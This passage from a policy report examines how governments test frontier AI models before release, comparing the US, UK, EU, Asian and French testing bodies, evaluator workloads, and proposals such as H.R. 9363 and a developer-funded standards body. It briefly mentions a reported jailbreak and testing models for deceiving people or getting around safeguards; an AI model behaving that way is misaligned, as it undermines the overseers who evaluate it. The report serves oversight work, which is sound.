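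If that is true, the policy had left room for British tests of Fable 5 and Astra before their release. An American review need not prevent British testing, but it can reduce the time available. Suppose a model is ready 30 days before its launch and the American review takes 21 days. UK AISI then has nine days, including weekends, unless the developer delays the launch. That is enough for automated tests and perhaps a short report, but not for expert work that takes weeks.

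The institute can still test a model after release, and it may find the same faults. But by then the developer has already designed its safeguards, and attackers can use the model too.

In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The United States had reversed its policy after he lobbied for a change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He did not list every model, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

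Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had argued in September that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He expected Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against the strongest version of his prediction, since Britain regained access within weeks. But it did so through political lobbying, and UK AISI's technical skill had not been enough to prevent the loss. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a worrying precedent and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

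Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests mandatory. A British law could help with models sold in Britain, but it would help much less with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. It also could not force the US government to let an American company hand over an unreleased model.

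### The EU's power to demand access

The EU takes a mandatory approach through the AI Act, which lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use this power if a company's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate large-scale risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that refuse access up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

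There is no public report that the AI Office has demanded access to any model since then. It may have made confidential requests, or the possibility of a fine may have led companies to cooperate informally. The Office had also held this power for only a few months by November.

The Act is weakest before a model reaches the market, which is when evaluators most want to use it. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considers whether the EU had any authority over the first Mythos model, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The Act applies to models on the EU market and, in some cases, where people in the EU use a system's output. CMS found it unclear whether that covers a model that Europeans can't use but that someone elsewhere uses to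 break into European systems. It thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

There is no public evidence that the AI Office received Mythos early. The best-documented European access is that of ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. After months of talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after the model's release, and still did not have Mythos 5.1.

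UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 before its release despite having no legal power to demand it, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September. For unreleased American models, a good working relationship with the developer has so far achieved more than the AI Act, provided that the US government doesn't object. This doesn't show that legal power is useless, because the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, and because American restrictions interrupted foreign access in June.

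### When several models arrive at once

A centre with all the access it wants can still run out of people. The time it has for each model is:

person-days per model = evaluators × working days ÷ number of models

Suppose a centre has eight evaluators and gets models 30 days before release, the longest period Executive Order 14409 provides for. That is about 21 working days, or 168 person-days across the team. If three models arrive together, the team has 56 person-days for each.

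On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to the journalist Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

| Working days of access | Total for eight evaluators | Per model, if two arrive | Per model, if three arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 168 person-days | 84 | 56 |
| 10 | 80 person-days | 40 | 27 |
| 5 | 40 person-days | 20 | 13 |
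| 3 | 24 person-days | 12 | 8 |

If building the test environments for one model takes an engineer ten weeks, or 50 working days, only six of the 56 person-days are left to run the tests, read the transcripts and write the report. A centre that already has its software can do much more.

The totals are also too optimistic, because evaluators specialise. If two of the eight are biologists, they have 42 person-days between them, or 14 for each of the three models, and a recusal or an illness could halve that. On the other hand, two products can share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Evaluators can then measure its capabilities once, with the safeguards off, and test only the safeguards separately for each product.

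More staff would help, but the centre would need 24 evaluators to give each of three models the 168 person-days that a single model would get. That is most of the 30 or so technical staff that the US centre probably has for all its work.

A longer access period would have the same effect. The earlier draft of the executive order, which Trump declined to sign, set a 90-day early-access period, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That is about 63 working days, in which the same eight people could have spent 168 person-days on each model.

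## Other ways to set up a testing centre

A longer access period would help any testing centre, but it would not affect who can dismiss the director or hold back a report. In 2026 the White House reportedly did both to the US centre without having to change a law. Other governments have chosen different legal forms for their centres. The United States has also faced this problem before. In 1974 Congress took two kinds of safety work away from bodies that had reasons to play down bad news.

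### Where other governments have put their centres

UK AISI is a unit of the science and technology ministry with no separate legal existence. Its link to the Prime Minister is mostly through individuals. When Ian Hogarth took charge of the institute's predecessor in 2023, he reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and the present vice-chair, Jade Leung, advises the Prime Minister. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law to make the institute an arm's-length body. Parliament has not passed one, so ministers could still close the institute or merge it with another without a vote. It has kept its money and staff under two governing parties because both wanted it, and nobody knows how it would fare under a government opposed to it.

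The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which appoints its head, assigns its staff and decides what it publishes. The AI Act requires the Commission to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but the Commission can reorganise the staff who do this. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert the Office if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Office's managers can't later deny having been warned, but they don't have to act on an alert.

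Japan, South Korea and Singapore put their centres inside existing institutions. Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry supervises. South Korea's is in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and Singapore's is in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. A host already has a payroll, laboratories and hiring rules that suit researchers, so a new centre can start quickly. A minister who dislikes a result also has to go through the host's managers to reach the person who wrote it. But the centre competes with the host's other projects, and a university group has little standing when it wants a ministry to act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but doesn't require the science minister to run an AI safety institute.

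France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025 without creating a new legal body. The institute coordinates the government's cyber security agency, the national measurement laboratory, a team of digital regulation experts and Inria. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly. This arrangement costs little, and no single dismissal could stop the work. But no particular person or team is required to put other work aside when a developer offers a model for ten days.

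The table compares these arrangements with the two American bodies that came out of the 1974 laws and with three proposals for the US centre. The entries on publication for the Asian centres are inferred from who runs each centre's host organisation.

| Body | Who appoints and removes the head | Who sets the budget | Who approves publication | Protection in statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre today | Commerce Secretary; the White House reportedly forced out one director | Congress, through NIST | NIST and the Commerce Department; the White House reportedly stopped assessments | None |
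| UK AISI | Ministers | Treasury and the science ministry | The science ministry | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU governments and Parliament | European Commission | For its tasks, not its form |
| Japan | Host agency | Government, through the host | Host agency | For the host only |
| South Korea | Host institute | Government, through the host | Host institute | The minister may run an institute but need not |
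| Singapore | University | Government research funders | University and funders | None |
| France | Each member keeps its own head | Each member's own funders | Each member, with the coordinators | For some members only |
| National Transportation Safety Board | President and Senate; removal only for cause | Congress | The board | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President and Senate; removal only for cause | Congress, mostly recovered through fees | The commission | Yes |
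| US centre under H.R. 9363 | Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director | Congress, through NIST | The centre's director, following NIST's review process | For five years |
| Federally funded research centre | The contractor that runs it | The sponsoring agency | Depends on the contract | A renewable contract |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board of independent experts would lead it | AI developers | Depends on its charter and federal overseer | None unless Congress acts |

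None of the AI testing centres has a head whose term is fixed by law, so Britain's success can't be due to its centre having stronger legal protection than the American one.

### The accident board that left its department

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It began work in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department, which funded it and provided administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, whose rules and inspectors the board often had to criticise.

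In 1972 a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door, but the Federal Aviation Administration left them to an informal arrangement with the manufacturer instead of making them compulsory. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an agency that investigates other agencies had to be "totally separate and independent" of them. The board has five members who serve five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. It sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no official may require it to submit the request for review first. The Transportation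 Secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department and explain any refusal.

After the National Transportation Safety Board separated from the Department of Transportation, the Transportation Secretary no longer controlled the budget of investigators who criticised the department. The board still could not order anyone to fix a defect, such as a faulty door. It also still relied on engineers from the companies involved in an accident, who know the aircraft best but have an interest in what the investigators conclude. An AI testing centre likewise depends on developers' engineers because they know the models best.

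Members' legal protection against dismissal has also proved weaker than it looks. A President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump removed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. That month the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other protected boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

The US could easily copy the 90-day reply without moving its centre. If the Commerce Secretary had to answer each serious finding in writing, officials could still reject a finding but could no longer ignore it without leaving a record. For a classified finding, the reply could go to the relevant committees of Congress.

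### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission had a sharper conflict of interest. From 1954 it had to both promote civilian nuclear power and make sure that reactors were safe. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, researchers from its own laboratories expressed doubts that the commission had been reluctant to make public.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety. Reactor development and weapons work went to another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. Congress also gave the new regulator its own research office, so that it would not have to rely entirely on research by the people promoting reactors.

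Many of the regulator's staff had worked for the old commission and kept their habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, a presidential inquiry chaired by John Kemeny found that the old commission's promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. The inquiry also thought that the five commissioners managed the agency badly, and recommended replacing them with a single administrator whose long term would not coincide with the President's. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

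The US centre has a smaller version of the old conflict, because it tests American models and also defends American technology against foreign regulation. Congress could move the second job to a trade office without creating a new agency. The nuclear case suggests that the transfer alone would not change how the centre's managers think.

Both precedents depend on legal powers that the centre does not have. Crash investigators can demand the wreckage and the company's records, and a utility can't run a reactor without a licence. An independent AI centre with only voluntary agreements could publish whatever it liked about the models it received, but companies might give it fewer. A major crash investigation also often takes a year or more, while an evaluator may have three weeks before a release. Crash investigators can recruit from many airlines, manufacturers and air forces, but most people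 who know how to build a frontier model work for a handful of companies, and making the centre independent would not change that.

### What H.R. 9363 would write into law

Codifying the centre, or writing its existence and duties into a statute, is the proposal that has gone furthest in Congress. Jay Obernolte argued for it by calling it "unhealthy" for every administration to set up a brand-new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios agreed that the centre should have its own law but wanted the centre to focus on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. The bill sets no minimum number of evaluations, so a future director could follow that preference and test very few models.

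The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee then amended and approved, keeps the centre in NIST but renames it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, would have to appoint a director for the centre within three months of the bill becoming law, which would end the current vacancy. But the appointee would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the Secretary could still replace them after four days, as happened to Collin Burns.

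The centre itself would be safer, but the section establishing it expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would still have legal protection when a new President takes office in January 2029, but would lose it in December 2031 unless Congress renewed the section.

The bill would do more to increase the centre's influence. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The centre would also have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, after coordinating with the intelligence and cyber security chiefs. The June executive order leaves a similar decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

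The director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to, and any release would follow NIST's usual review as far as practicable. This gives the director a legal basis for publishing, but a Secretary who can dismiss the director can still discourage it. Developers would also have to consent before the centre published information they had provided. A score the centre calculated itself may not count as such information, but a developer could argue that it does if the evaluators obtained it from an unreleased model. The centre could therefore be free to publish about open Chinese models but have trouble naming American ones.

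The same confidentiality clause could make developers more candid. Under it, neither federal nor state governments could regulate a company's related activities using what the company had told the centre. If the clause had been law in June and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak to the centre itself, the company could have argued that the Commerce Department was not allowed to base export restrictions on the report. Officials could still use the same information if they learned it from someone else. But the clause might prevent a regulator from acting on a danger that a company had disclosed.

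The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, for as much as the Vice President's official salary of roughly $290,000. The 15 posts equal about half of the centre's current technical staff. The maximum salary is about $93,000 above the centre's top advertised salary, so paying it to all 15 would cost about $1.4 million a year more. It would be enough to match the pay of an engineer who earns $250,000 at an ordinary software company, but someone with a $1 million offer would still lose about $1.4 million over two years.

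The bill provides no money, and access would stay voluntary. According to the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment on funding and the reimbursement of loans, which is a problem for a centre that relies partly on a loan. Members added standards for AI agents and research on how models reach their outputs, which would mean more work for the same staff.

Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and three Republicans (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the committee's bills from Obernolte's AI package had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. There was no public report of a floor vote by the start of that month, and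 the bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

Two earlier bills cleared committee in 2024 but went no further. The same House committee approved an earlier version that September, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The other was a Senate bill. Maria Cantwell and three other senators from both parties introduced a new version in February 2026, as MeriTalk reported. The idea has little open opposition, but Congress has not treated it as urgent enough to give it floor time.

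### A fixed term for the director

Congress could add a fixed term to H.R. 9363 in a few lines, using the Commerce Department's Census Bureau as a model. The bureau's director has a five-year term, and the President must give Congress written reasons at least 60 days before removing the director. A similar rule would not have kept Burns in the job, but the administration would have had to explain his removal, and he would have had two months to work.

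Fixed terms have a poor recent record. The census director, Robert Santos, resigned in early 2025 with almost two years left in his term. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a few hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. She was in the second year of a four-year term. A testing centre also produces numbers that can embarrass a President, and a term without a limit on removal would not protect its director from being dismissed over them.

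Courts might more readily uphold a limit on removing the centre's director than one on removing the head of an agency. They have traditionally let Congress restrict the dismissal of lower officials whom a department head appoints, though the law on removal has been moving in the President's favour.

The length of the term also matters. A candidate who left a $1 million job for the centre's top advertised salary would give up about $4 million over five years, compared with $1.6 million over two. A three-year term would attract more people from industry and still give staff and developers someone to rely on. It would ease the problem of tenure but would not change funding, pay or access.

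### An independent agency or a higher office

Several proposals would take the work out of NIST. The broader draft law that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would have made the centre a separate part of the Commerce Department. The centre could have charged fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licensed, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. Fees would have made it less dependent on Congress's yearly funding decisions. It could also have paid its experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. LawAI, a legal research group, described the centre's new role as "quasi-regulatory".

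The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July, would give most of these duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, who could write rules, receive incident reports and license auditors. The online critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions the testing centre. The new office would outrank the centre and need many of the same specialists. The critique also lists Paul Christiano among the centre's recent departures. If that is right, the centre has lost its best-known technical leader since July.

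Other plans go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a National AI Charter Authority that would manage federal testing and be funded by fees from the companies it charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports.

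The pause in the Sanders and Casar bills would give developers a strong reason to help the department recruit, because they could not train or release anything until it had its staff. Milder plans lack this incentive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the US centre must evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer may go ahead if the centre misses a deadline. If the centre could finish two evaluations a month and developers submitted four models, half of them would reach the public without a completed test, and developers would gain nothing from a better-staffed centre. Under the bills, however, a hiring problem could halt the whole industry, which is one reason they have little chance of passing.

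An independent agency would need its own legal, personnel, purchasing and computer security staff, which NIST now provides. If it needed 15 such people at $280,000 each, they would cost $4.2 million, which is 42% of a $10 million budget but only about 4% of a $100 million one. Independence therefore makes sense for a much bigger centre than the present one. It would also do little to ease the shortage of evaluators unless Congress freed the agency from federal pay limits.

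The strongest argument for the expense is political trust. After reports that the White House had brought the centre closer to itself, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists stressed the importance of nonpartisan experts to the Associated Press, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. A board with members from both parties could make suppression harder, because a dissenting member could object in public. But Senate confirmation, if a director or board needs it, can take a long time.

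*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members to override a veto. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the most bipartisan of these efforts, and may go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican sponsor.

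### A federally funded research centre

The government could also pay an outside organisation to do the testing through a federally funded research and development centre. This is a laboratory or institute that a university, nonprofit or company runs for a government agency under a long-term contract. Many of the national nuclear laboratories work this way. NIST already sponsors one for cyber security, which the nonprofit MITRE has run since 2014, so NIST's lawyers know how to set one up.

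This form helps most with hiring. The staff are not civil servants, so the federal pay ceiling does not apply to them. The government reimburses contractors for individual pay up to a cap of more than $600,000 a year, although most nonprofits pay far less. The operator could also hire foreign researchers for unclassified tests. Federal purchasing rules give such centres access to sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors do not get, and require them to stay free of conflicts of interest.

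Higher salaries without a bigger budget would mean a smaller team. If the average full cost per person rose from $280,000 to $450,000, a $10 million centre with $7 million to spend on staff could employ 15 people instead of 25. The sponsoring agency would still decide how much work to commission, and the contract would determine who could publish the results. Contracts run for up to five years at a time. It would be harder for the White House to remove the operator's director than to remove a federal official, but the government could decline to renew the contract or order fewer tests.

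Access would stay voluntary, and developers might worry about giving their most valuable secrets to a private organisation. NIST would therefore need to keep a few senior evaluators of its own to negotiate with companies, brief officials and notice when the contractor's work was poor. This arrangement is probably the quickest way around the pay ceiling, since it may not need a new law, but it would not stop the sponsor from suppressing a finding.

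### A standards body funded by developers

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under his plan, leading AI companies would pay for the new body and supply most of its hardware and technical talent. A board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" would run it, according to SiliconANGLE.

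Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the system worked, the government could later make the review compulsory for models released in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. The body would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

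The idea had unusually broad support. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion (Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the proposal (cited in Fortune, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum*, 2026). Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it.

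A testing centre funded by AI developers would have plenty of money, though it would have other problems. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, its budget would be $100 million, ten times the US centre's appropriation. It could pay market salaries and keep working through a government shutdown. It might also get access to models more easily, because developers would have helped to design the rules.

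It would also depend heavily on a few companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. If one of five AI companies left a voluntary body, the body would lose a fifth of its money, and perhaps engineers and computers too. A compulsory fee would remove that threat. Borrowed staff are a harder problem, because the criminal law on federal employees' conflicts of interest would not normally apply to a private body. The body would have to write equally strict rules of its own.

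FINRA also relies on the SEC, a federal agency that understands its work, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could delay a model's release would probably need a similar check, but the SEC has no particular skill in judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Fortune calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to this kind of body, though the futures trading regulator has a comparable arrangement. Neither agency's powers extend to AI models, so a compulsory scheme would almost certainly need a new law.

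The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that such a body's success depends on design choices made at the start. For the US centre, the most important of these may be the choice of federal overseer. If the centre were the overseer, the industry could pay for routine tests while government evaluators repeated a sample and did the classified work. The centre would need to keep the right to test any model the industry body had passed, and enough engineers to do so.
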